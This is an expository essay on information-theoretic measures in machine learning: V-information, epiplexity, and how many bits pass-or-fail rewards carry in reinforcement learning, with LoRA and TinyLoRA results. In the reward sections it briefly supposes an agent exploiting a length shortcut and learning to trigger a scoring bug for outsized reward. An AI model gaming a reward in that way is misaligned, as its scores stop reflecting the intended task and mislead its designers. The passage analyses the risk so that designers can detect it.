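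Deleting part of a signal shows where its usable information lies. In a collection of tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, the text contained 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information about the category. After everything except 50 potentially offensive words was deleted, 0.490 bits remained, so a model could do fairly well without understanding the sentences.

Subtracting one V-information from another does not show what a signal adds to what a predictor already has. The lock is an extreme case. The decryption key alone has no information about the lock's key, and the display alone has almost none that is usable, but together they determine it. Hewitt and his co-authors therefore define *conditional V-information*:

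I_V(X → Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X).

If the baseline B is the decryption key, the display of a 40-bit lock carries 40 bits.

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses these quantities to build ten tests for datasets. Each test checks whether the usable information in a signal, or in one of its features, is above or below a tolerance of 0.01 bits. The paper applies the tests to records of which of two responses people preferred, which developers use to train reward models. In one dataset from Reddit, the preferred response is the one with more upvotes. For T5, a small language model, the two texts contained 0.117 bits about the preference, out of at most 1 bit. The difference in their lengths alone contained 0.066 bits, more than half as much.

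The text contained another 0.069 bits beyond the length. The two parts add up to 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 bits in the whole text. This would be impossible with mutual information, because anyone who has the text can work out its length. Telling the model the length may have saved it a calculation it does badly, though the 0.018-bit difference is small enough to be estimation error.

Zhang and colleagues also removed pairs with negative PVI from a dataset of preferences for harmless responses, which reduced it from 43,000 pairs to 35,000. A model trained on the remaining pairs gave the preferred response the higher probability 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% without filtering and 60.7% after removing pairs at random. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, filtering made little difference to accuracy but removed almost half the data.

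In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) measured how usable information changed over time for machines and for people. They drew on over six million Etsy product listings and had GPT-5-mini select or pass on each listing in their sample. They trained a smaller model to predict these decisions with and without the listing's text, using equal numbers of each decision so that usable information could be at most 1 bit. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits. Later listings contained 0.143 bits more, or 0.117 bits more after controlling for factors such as price and reviews.

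For human readers, the estimated change was −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). This estimate relies on people's own judgements of how predictable their choices were. AI-polished prose probably does not explain the increase for machines, because having GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings added only 0.019 bits. But the data are observational, so they do not show that sellers were writing for machines. Poor listings may just have become easier to reject.

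### From behaviour to reward

A designer could apply the same definition to rewards. I_V(behaviour → reward) measures how well a bounded predictor can predict an attempt's reward from the attempt itself. Xu and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as a topic for future work, so this application is an inference from their definition, and no theorem supports it. The preference datasets come closest to measuring this quantity.

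*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to form an internal representation that keeps information relevant to human preferences and discards the rest. It defines both goals with mutual information, which does not depend on what the model can compute.

V-information could help a designer look for shortcuts. If length carries most of the usable information about a reward, an agent with limits similar to the predictor's is likely to discover early in training that longer answers earn higher rewards. The conditional form, I_V(behaviour → proxy reward | true reward), is more specific because it measures the usable information that behaviour provides about the proxy beyond what the true reward already provides. A high value means that the proxy rewards something predictable that the designer did not ask for.

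These numbers would need to be remeasured during training, because they describe attempts drawn from the current policy, which training changes. A low value is also ambiguous, since the reward may be noisy, nearly constant or too complicated for predictors in V. A model that can predict a reward may still be unable to earn it.

### What a fraction of a bit can be worth

The main objection to using V-information in this way is that it scores forecasts by log loss, while the value of a decision depends on what is at stake. Tuisov (2026) analyses this difference for ordinary mutual information in *Search as Computation Allocation*. If the decision is a forecast scored by log loss, the information gained equals the loss avoided. With other loss functions, choosing the more informative observation can be arbitrarily bad.

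For example, suppose someone loses $1 for wrongly guessing a fair coin toss and $1,000 for wrongly guessing whether a machine is faulty. One machine in a hundred is faulty. Seeing the coin before guessing provides 1 bit and saves 50 cents on average, while inspecting the machine provides only 0.08 bits but saves $10.

Tuisov also proves that an observation with I nats of mutual information can reduce the expected loss by at most L·√(I/2), where L is the largest possible loss. This limit can be substantial even when I is small. For an observation with 0.01 bits, it is 5.9% of L, or $59,000 if L is $1 million. The proof does not cover V-information, but it suggests that a tolerance of 0.01 bits is not always safe.

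*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) studies decisions in which the computation used counts against the payoff. In one example, a person may bet on whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If half the numbers are prime and she has no time to calculate, she should pass. A quick test that is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03 bits of information, but it makes answering worth $200 on average.

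In their framework, the person chooses a program, and her utility depends on both its output and its complexity, such as its running time. The value of a signal is the expected utility of the best program she can choose after receiving it, minus that of the best program she could choose before. In their example, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth $1 million to her. The first 20 digits of the combination tell her nothing about the number, so the standard calculation of the value of information gives zero. But if she has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, learning these digits raises her expected winnings from about $0.95 to $1 million.

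The V-information from these digits to the secret number is also zero. Conditional V-information is a better measure. If the safe is an encrypted file that the predictor already has, the digits carry nearly all of the 10 bits needed to identify the number for predictors with time for 2²⁰ attempts. But they would carry the same amount of information if the number were worth $1.

A signal can also determine the answer and still be worth almost nothing. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a correct guess of a number between 1 and 100 earns 100 points. An informant will reveal the number to anyone who can factor the product of two large primes. If computation doesn't reduce the score, the offer is worth 99 points, because a blind guess already earns 1 point on average. If factoring is hard and computation does reduce the score, the offer is worth almost nothing.

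V-information sets a fixed limit on computation, as K^t does, whereas Halpern and Pass penalize its use, as Levin's Kt does. Under a penalty, people may ignore evidence that they could have used. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that someone who incurs a small penalty for each piece of evidence they read will stop after a certain number of pieces, which could explain why first impressions carry so much weight.

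One remedy is to replace log loss with the task's actual loss. According to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), the statistician DeGroot generalised entropy and mutual information to arbitrary loss functions. Combined with a predictive family V, his generalisation would measure how much a signal reduces the loss of the best decision rule in V. The designer would then have to specify the loss, and the results would no longer be in bits comparable across tasks.

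For rewards, log loss is most misleading when a rare behaviour has a very large reward. Suppose an ordinary attempt scores 1 point, but one in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives 1,000 points. Even a perfect predictor of the reward would gain only 0.0015 bits from seeing the behaviour, well below the tolerance in *Data Checklist*. An agent that learned to trigger the bug every time would score about 900 times its previous average.

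## How much of the data is learnable structure?

Pseudoentropy and V-information depend on how well a bounded observer can predict a signal, but not on how much the observer has to learn to predict it. The best predictor of a million fair coin tosses contains almost no structure, while a good predictor of English contains spelling, grammar and many facts, though it also often gets the next word wrong. Several definitions try to measure this structure separately from the remaining noise.

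### Sophistication and logical depth

Koppel (1988) defined *sophistication* by splitting a description of a string into a program, which holds the structure, and the data that the program needs as input. The program and data together may be at most c bits longer than the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and the sophistication is the length of the shortest program that meets this limit. It is tiny for 1,000 coin tosses, because the program can be "print the data", and for an alternating string, because the whole description is short. The program must halt on every input. Otherwise it could always be a general-purpose interpreter, and the data would hold all the structure.

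Bennett (1988) instead measured time, defining the *logical depth* of a string as the number of steps a nearly shortest program needs to print it. Coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program just copies them out, and so are alternating digits, which a simple loop prints quickly. A string is deep only if it has a short program that takes a long time to run.

Finzi and colleagues argue that such measures fit real observers badly because they allow unlimited computation. The swirls in two mixing fluids look complicated, but a short program could reproduce them by simulating the physics from simple starting conditions. Examples of sophisticated strings are also very hard to find. Chaitin proved that for any formal system of axioms there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. A string's sophistication can't much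 exceed its Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies to sophistication. L is often only a few thousand bits, far less than a large AI model stores.

Replacing K with K^t does not solve the problem. Suppose we add a timer to the interpreter that stops every program after t steps. The interpreter then halts on every input, so it qualifies as the structure, and the data can be the shortest program that prints the string within t steps. Every string's sophistication is therefore at most the length of the timed interpreter, which is tiny.

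### The two-part code

Epiplexity applies the same split to a random source X, usually a whole dataset, and limits the running time of the model. A permitted model P is a program that can, within T steps, both compute the probability of any string and draw samples. Its two-part code consists of the program itself and the data encoded with its probabilities. Let P* be the model with the shortest total:

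P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The epiplexity is the first part, S_T(X) = |P*|, and the *time-bounded entropy* is the second, H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A 50-bit program that models the coin as fair needs another 10,000 bits to encode the tosses. A 100-bit program with the correct bias needs only 4,690. If no program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 100 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 4,690 bits. With only 50 tosses, the fair-coin program would have the smaller total, 100 bits compared with 123, because including the bias would save fewer bits than the 50 it adds to the program. This is why epiplexity typically grows with the size of the dataset.

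The total is at least the Shannon entropy and at most the length of the data plus a constant. More computing time cannot increase the total, but it can move bits from one part to the other.

### Three theorems

Under Theorem 9 of Finzi and colleagues, the output of a pseudorandom generator is almost entirely noise. If the output has n bits and no efficient test has an advantage greater than ε, then for any polynomial time limit

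n − 2 − nε < H(output) ≤ n + c and S(output) ≤ c + nε.

For the generator that stretches 128 bits to 1,000, the time-bounded entropy is at least about 998 bits.

The proof uses a good model as a test to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. A model saves at least t bits only on strings to which it gives a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). There can be at most 2^(n−t) such strings, so n coin tosses produce one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the generator produced them noticeably more often, anyone could tell its output from coin tosses by checking the model's probabilities. The model can therefore save 1 bit on at most about half the outputs, 2 bits on a quarter, and so on, for an average of at most about one bit. Encoding the data thus takes nearly all of the n + c bits available, which leaves only a constant number for the model.

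Theorem 12 follows from this. The seed has a time-bounded entropy of about 128 bits and the output about 1,000, so a short deterministic program added about 872 bits of noise, up to a constant. Computation adds little if a short, fast program can undo it, so Finzi and colleagues advise makers of synthetic data to use transformations without such an inverse.

Theorem 10 shows that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows without limit. Its proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, which maps each input x to an output that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The source fixes one key and produces a random x together with its output. A model that contains the key can predict the output perfectly. Each short program can model the source well for only a negligible fraction of keys, and there are too few short programs to cover all the keys, so for at least one key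 the best model must be long.

The guaranteed growth is only proportional to log n, and log₂n is about 20 when n is a million. The bound is this weak because the argument can rule out only polynomially many programs, and there are already polynomially many with lengths around log n. A stronger assumption about the pseudorandom function would rule out longer programs. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far from the power-law growth they estimate for some natural data.

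The proof also shows that epiplexity can count structure that is not "learnable" in practice. The definition counts a model that contains the key, even though no efficient learner could find the key from examples, because the outputs would look random to it. As with V-information, the definition does not limit the time spent searching for the model. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) likewise describes epiplexity as a static, in-principle quantity that does not depend on how learning happens. Estimates from real training runs avoid this problem because they include only structure that a learner has found.

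### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

The number of bits in a network's weights is a poor estimate of how much it has learned. A network with a billion parameters takes up the same space on disk after training on ten examples as after training on ten billion. Finzi and colleagues therefore describe a network by the training that produced it.

In *prequential coding*, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, both sides train on that batch, and they continue with the next. Each token takes as many bits as the network's loss on it, so the length of the whole message is the area under the training loss curve. The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the final network would need to encode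 the same data:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂(1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_M(Zᵢ))],

where Zᵢ is the i-th token, Pᵢ is the network just before training on it, and P_M is the final network. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens, then stays at 3 for another nine million. The message is 32.5 million bits long. Encoding the same data with the final network would take 30 million bits, which leaves 2.5 million for the network itself. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for repetitive data, because it falls almost at once. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same area to measure a model's complexity, so a simple model is one that a network learns from few samples.

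This estimate is not rigorous. A shorter code for the data may exist, in which case the subtraction removes too much and the result may be less than the network's true description length. The subtraction also relies on the symmetry of information, which fails under time limits if one-way functions exist. Even if the number of bits were right, a program of that length might take too long to rebuild the network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that the subtraction gives a number but no method for compressing the network and recovering it.

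Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, supply part of the missing theory. They prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the area is on average an upper bound on a description length of its trained parameters. In their experiments on two labelled image datasets, the area also correlated with the network's generalization error, with a coefficient above 0.9. But in most of the epiplexity experiments, the networks are trained on each example only once and still have a substantial loss at the end, so the theorem does not apply to them.

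*Requential coding* does provide a real code. It uses two networks, a *student* and a *teacher*, and the teacher usually trains on real data. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of possible training batches, and the sender selects one so that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution. The receiver has the same student and random seed, so it can generate the same list and needs only the number of the selected batch. Both sides then train the student on that batch.

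The length of each message depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between teacher and student, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's data with the student's predictions. If the divergence is 10 bits, the sender searches about 1,000 batches, and the chosen batch's number takes roughly 10 bits to send, plus a small overhead. If the two networks agree, almost any batch will do and the message is only a few bits long, however random the batch is. The code length for the student is approximately the sum of these divergences over training.

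Researchers who only want the length can sample batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, without sending anything. Qiu and colleagues calculate that this takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, while Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower in practice. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two correlate well across the datasets Finzi and colleagues tested. They recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings and the requential one for accuracy. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), training a network directly on epiplexity would require a signal for each batch that takes little computation, and neither estimate naturally provides one.

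For each computing budget, Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes and keep the one with the shortest two-part code. Training a network of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, which count towards the budget. With requential coding, the length of the code they keep is an upper bound on the shortest total length, but the length of its model part is not an upper bound on epiplexity, because a better program might have a longer model and leave less noise.

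### Three cellular automata

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A rule determines each cell's next value using only its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, given the starting row, and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of such data. The starting row determines the final one, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero for every rule. The programs that generate the data are also nearly identical. For the trained networks, though, the rules had very different results:

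| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | soon reached its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | did not fall | near the maximum | almost none |
| 54 | complex, partly predictable | kept falling slowly | medium | high |

Under rule 54, small patterns called gliders move along the row and collide. A network that has too little compute to simulate every update can still make useful predictions by learning how gliders behave.

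With more computing power, this structure can disappear. In a version with 64 updates of rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. At low compute budgets, the direct networks had the shorter total description, and their epiplexity at first rose with compute. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks had the shorter total description, and both that total and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the simple rule. They expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where the simple rule might be the laws of physics and no real observer would have enough compute to simulate them.

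*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a risk model given only simulated price paths may have to learn how margin calls and forced sales turn into a crisis. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the paths given that code can fall sharply.

A predictor may also need a method that the generating program does not contain. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues drew a random table of transition probabilities for eight symbols, generated a sequence of 512 symbols from it, and hid part of the table from the network. The generating program only has to look up probabilities, but a network that predicts well also has to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. The estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

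### The same chess games in two orders

Like time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, time-bounded entropy can depend on the order in which an observer reads the data. If f is a one-way permutation of the n-bit strings, the entropy is higher when the observer predicts f(x) before x than when it predicts x first. As n grows, the gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

To test whether order also affects structure, Finzi and colleagues used games from the chess site Lichess. They wrote each game either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict because it requires inferring how the game went from the final board, whereas the board follows routinely from the moves. They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on about five billion tokens in each order. Both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were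 higher with the board first. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics common to both orders.

They then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter network trained on each order, using 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly better at sorting positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much.

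Higher epiplexity could explain the board-first network's advantage on the sorting task, but so could the task's format. The task requires predictions from a board, which the board-first network had practised making, while the other network had only written boards at the end of a game. The puzzles present a sequence of moves instead, and the board-first network had no advantage on them.

### Does epiplexity predict transfer?

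A network trained on data with more structure may do better on new tasks, because it can reuse what it learned. Finzi and colleagues first estimated the information in text, chess games and small greyscale images, using the same computing budget for each. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images had the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact values of pixels. This fits the common observation that training on text transfers more widely than training on images, but three datasets cannot establish the cause.

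They also extrapolated to larger datasets using published *scaling laws*, which describe how loss falls as networks and datasets grow. If the part of the loss that depends on the amount of training data D falls as (D₀/D)^β, the prequential estimate for a dataset of 𝒟 tokens approaches

S = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · 𝒟^(1−β)

as compute grows. With their constants and a trillion tokens, this gives about 90 billion bits for text, or 11 gigabytes, and about 5 billion bits for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Even for text, that is only about 3% of the total description. The comparison depends on the encoding, since the estimate for images rose significantly when learned codes replaced raw pixels.

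In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the transfer hypothesis "largely untested" and test it more directly. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter network on each of five sources: arXiv papers, GitHub code, general web text, PubMed and Wikipedia. The prequential estimate of epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with the networks' average accuracy on seven tasks they had not trained on (p = 0.05). The size of the networks' weights had almost no correlation with that accuracy (0.01). But with only five data points, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.88 correlation runs from about zero to 0.99. The sources also differ in other ways, such as how closely they resemble the test questions.

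The second test used epiplexity to choose training data. During training, an algorithm called EpiSelect predicts which kinds of text will add the most epiplexity and samples them more often. Su and colleagues compared it with no selection and with ADO, an earlier method that favours data on which the loss is falling quickly. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks over three training runs.

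| Network size | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The gain over no selection is about one percentage point. The advantage over ADO is negligible for the smaller network and half a point for the larger one. This is modest evidence that epiplexity is useful for selecting data. Su and colleagues note that their algorithm maximises a convenient proxy for epiplexity and is not guaranteed to maximise epiplexity itself. The study is also not an independent replication, because two of its authors, Qiu and Wilson, helped to develop epiplexity.

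Even a strong average correlation would not show that a dataset is useful for a particular purpose. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whatever its content, and that a high value does not guarantee better performance on any specific task. A network could learn a great deal from a large collection of chess games, for example, without getting better at translating French. V-information does measure relevance to a chosen target, but not how much a predictor had to learn.

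### Four sources compared

The table compares the definitions on four sources that each produce n = 1 million bits. The pseudorandom generator has a random 128-bit seed and a program of length c. The periodic source prints 0101… or 1010… with equal probability. "Constant" means a small number of bits that does not grow with n.

K and K^t apply to single strings, so their rows describe a typical output. The other measures apply only to sources. The distinction matters for epiplexity because, if the generator's seed were fixed, the best model could contain the seed, and up to 128 + c bits would count as structure. V-information also needs a target, so its row shows how much the first half of the output helps fast predictors predict the second half. Nobody knows the exact probability distribution of natural text, so the entries for natural text, where they exist, are bounds or estimates.

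| Measure | Uniform noise | Pseudorandom output | Periodic string | Natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | about n | at most 128 + c | constant | below n; compression gives only upper bounds |
| K^t | about n | at most 128 + c | constant | at least K; only upper bounds in practice |
| Pseudoentropy | n | about n | 1 bit | not measurable without a known distribution |
| V-information | 0 | almost 0 | 1 bit | above 0; depends on V |
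| Time-bounded entropy | about n | about n | about 1 bit | most of the total description |
| Epiplexity | constant | about constant | constant | grows with the amount of text |

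## How many bits does a reward deliver per attempt?

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text, and it is given the right answer at every position. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single number. Shannon's entropy limits how much information that number can carry, and the limit depends only on how often attempts pass.

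### A ceiling set by the pass rate

If an attempt passes with probability p, the entropy of its reward is

h(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p).

Let θ be whatever the agent is trying to learn, such as the key of the lock, and let r be the reward for an attempt a. The information that the reward gives about θ is

I(θ; r | a) = H(r | a) − H(r | θ, a) ≤ H(r | a) ≤ h(p).

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the second because knowing the attempt cannot raise the reward's entropy on average. The attempt alone gives the agent no new information about θ, since the agent produced it from information it already had.

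| Chance of passing | Ceiling per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ (a blind guess at the 40-bit lock) | about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits |

These figures are averages over passes and failures, which give very different amounts of information. A correct guess at the lock gives the agent all 40 bits, while a wrong guess rules out only one of 1.1 trillion keys and gives about 10⁻¹² bits.

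Averaging the pass rate over many problems can make the ceiling on bits per attempt look too high. If an agent always solves the same half of its problems and never solves the rest, its average pass rate is 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 1 bit. But once the agent can predict which problems it will solve, each reward carries 0 bits.

The limits per attempt add up over a training run, so N pass-or-fail rewards carry at most N bits. Counting the possible outcomes gives the same limit. If two runs have the same starting policy, problems and random seed, only the rewards can make them differ. There are 2ᴺ possible sequences of N rewards, so training can end in at most 2ᴺ different policies.

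A reward with more possible values can deliver more bits per attempt. When the 40-bit lock gives one point for every matching bit, the score of a guess has an entropy of at most 3.7 bits, so the agent needs at least 11 guesses to identify the key. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it needs about 550 billion guesses on average.

### How many bits there are to learn

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) contains an early argument about how much information rewards must carry. It describes AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could explain its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. In one example, the agent must learn a relation R between objects and their properties, such as which objects are red.

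If a teacher shows the agent correct pairs of objects and properties, each pair can carry many bits, so the agent can learn R in far fewer than K(R) rounds. The rewards then only have to teach the agent to answer questions by completing pairs, which takes about the same number of bits however complicated R is.

If the teacher only asks questions and marks the answers right or wrong, the rewards have to carry all of R, which is about K(R) bits, the length of R's shortest program. With at most one bit per round, this takes at least K(R) rounds. Hutter expects it will often take many more, because early answers are rarely right. If K(R) is 10,000 bits and the pass rate stays at 1%, it takes about 124,000 rounds.

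Hutter's argument is informal and assumes that the agent starts out knowing nothing about R. A pretrained model may need far fewer bits, because the relevant quantity is the length of the shortest program for R given the model. For example, if the model already follows a good strategy in one attempt out of 1,000, about 10 bits are enough to single it out.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that an optimal deterministic policy carries exactly n·log₂m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, if all possible dynamics are equally likely at the start. With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so an agent that learned only from such rewards would need at least 200 attempts to learn an optimal policy. Most agents also see the effects of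 their actions, and the one-bit limit does not apply to what they learn from those observations.

### Training with very small updates

If rewards carry few bits, the changes they make to a model should fit into few parameters. Researchers can test this with *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix W in a network and trains only a small addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA.

Here γ is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices. Their shared dimension, the *rank*, determines how many parameters are trained.

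*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) trained models on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched the best accuracy of full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. In supervised training, where models learn to predict written answers token by token, low-rank LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded its capacity.

Thinking Machines had expected this difference based on a count of bits. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 update to the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million trainable parameters.

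The result fits the count but does not confirm it, because an update with so much spare capacity might have matched full fine-tuning even if the rewards had carried more information. In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis (2026) gave a smaller model one reward either per attempt, per reasoning step or per token. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in all three cases, within the noise of a 100-problem test. But each run had only 1,600 attempts, so even one reward per token may not have carried enough information to fill the smallest update's capacity.

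Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far smaller updates. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two directions in which each weight matrix stretches its inputs most and recombines them using fixed random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the two directions and stay fixed, so training changes only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ. If all the matrices in the network share these coefficients, the whole update can be a single number.

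The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH500 contains harder ones. The average covers these and four other maths tests.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
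| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters produced two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, so differences in set-up may affect these fractions.

Morris and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K alone. With 13 parameters, it scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised training. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. For this experiment, the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76%, not the 88.2% in the table, so reinforcement learning with 13 parameters gained either 15 points or about 3. Its advantage over supervised training is the same either way.

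The 13 trained parameters took up 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Training on GSM8K made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, so the 90,000 rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits. But the rewards could affect the final model only through those 13 parameters, so the model retained at most 208 bits, about 0.2% of those 90,000 bits.

Such a small update probably did not teach the model mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five parameters.

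All these experiments used maths problems. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) also covered programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a larger LoRA update with rewards, then trained a TinyLoRA update to imitate it and rounded the TinyLoRA parameters to save space. The small updates kept 84% to 97% of the larger ones' performance and were on average 14,796 times as compressible.

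Zhu and colleagues wanted small updates because a model that has absorbed few bits cannot have memorised much of its training data. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems falls below accuracy on m training problems by at most about

√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where C is the size of the update in bits. The formula assumes many attempts at each problem. For a 208-bit update, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the limit is about 10 percentage points. For 3 million parameters of 16 bits each, it is far above 100 points and guarantees nothing.

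A different search method can find a small update with far fewer rewards. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with *Bayesian optimisation* for training TinyLoRA updates on ten models. GRPO is a common policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Bayesian optimisation tries a setting of the parameters, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting.

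When training up to four parameters, Bayesian optimisation generally matched or beat GRPO. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts on average, while GRPO used 101,000. Accuracy was measured with the model always choosing its most probable next token. Bayesian optimisation can train for that directly and GRPO cannot, which may explain part of the advantage. Even so, 2,000 rewards carry at most 2,000 bits, and the method used only their totals. A count of passes out of 100 carries at most 6.7 bits. GRPO therefore had far more information than this small update required.

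### A score for every token

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes training with a much denser signal. A student model writes an attempt, and a teacher model scores each token by

log π_teacher − log π_student,

where the two πs are the probabilities that the models gave to that token. The student therefore loses points for tokens that it considers much more likely than the teacher does. An attempt of N tokens yields N scores instead of one.

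To compare the two signals, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems using pass-or-fail rewards. They then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 training steps, while training with rewards had taken 70. Shorter attempts and smaller batches saved further compute, for a total reduction by a factor of 50 to 100.

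This comparison does not isolate the effect of extra bits, because the teacher had already found the policy that the student learned. Anyone starting without a teacher would still have needed the 70 steps. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, and that distillation is a shortcut for learning a strategy once someone has found it.

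A dense signal, such as thousands of teacher scores per attempt, also does not guarantee success. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher has capabilities that are new to the student.

### Why does reinforcement learning work with so few bits?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning offers 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining. For most of pretraining, each token carries about 3 bits of new information. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass-or-fail reward, which carries at most 1 bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long software tasks, an attempt may run to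 a million tokens.

The difference is also large for short answers if the model rarely succeeds. Suppose the right answer is one of 100,000 tokens and the model has no idea which. Seeing the answer gives it 16.6 bits, but finding out whether one guess is right gives it only 0.00018 bits on average.

These calculations compare upper limits, which may differ greatly from how many bits a model absorbs and how useful those bits are. This may explain why the calculations seem hard to reconcile with how quickly reinforcement learning can improve a model.

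Pretraining also falls well short of its ceiling. Finzi and colleagues estimate that a trillion tokens of text contain only about 0.09 bits of learnable structure per token. Comparing this estimate with reinforcement learning's ceiling of 0.0001 bits reduces the gap from a factor of 30,000 to about 900, but the comparison is still unfair because only the pretraining figure estimates what can be learned. In the 13-parameter experiment, the model absorbed at most 0.002 bits per attempt.

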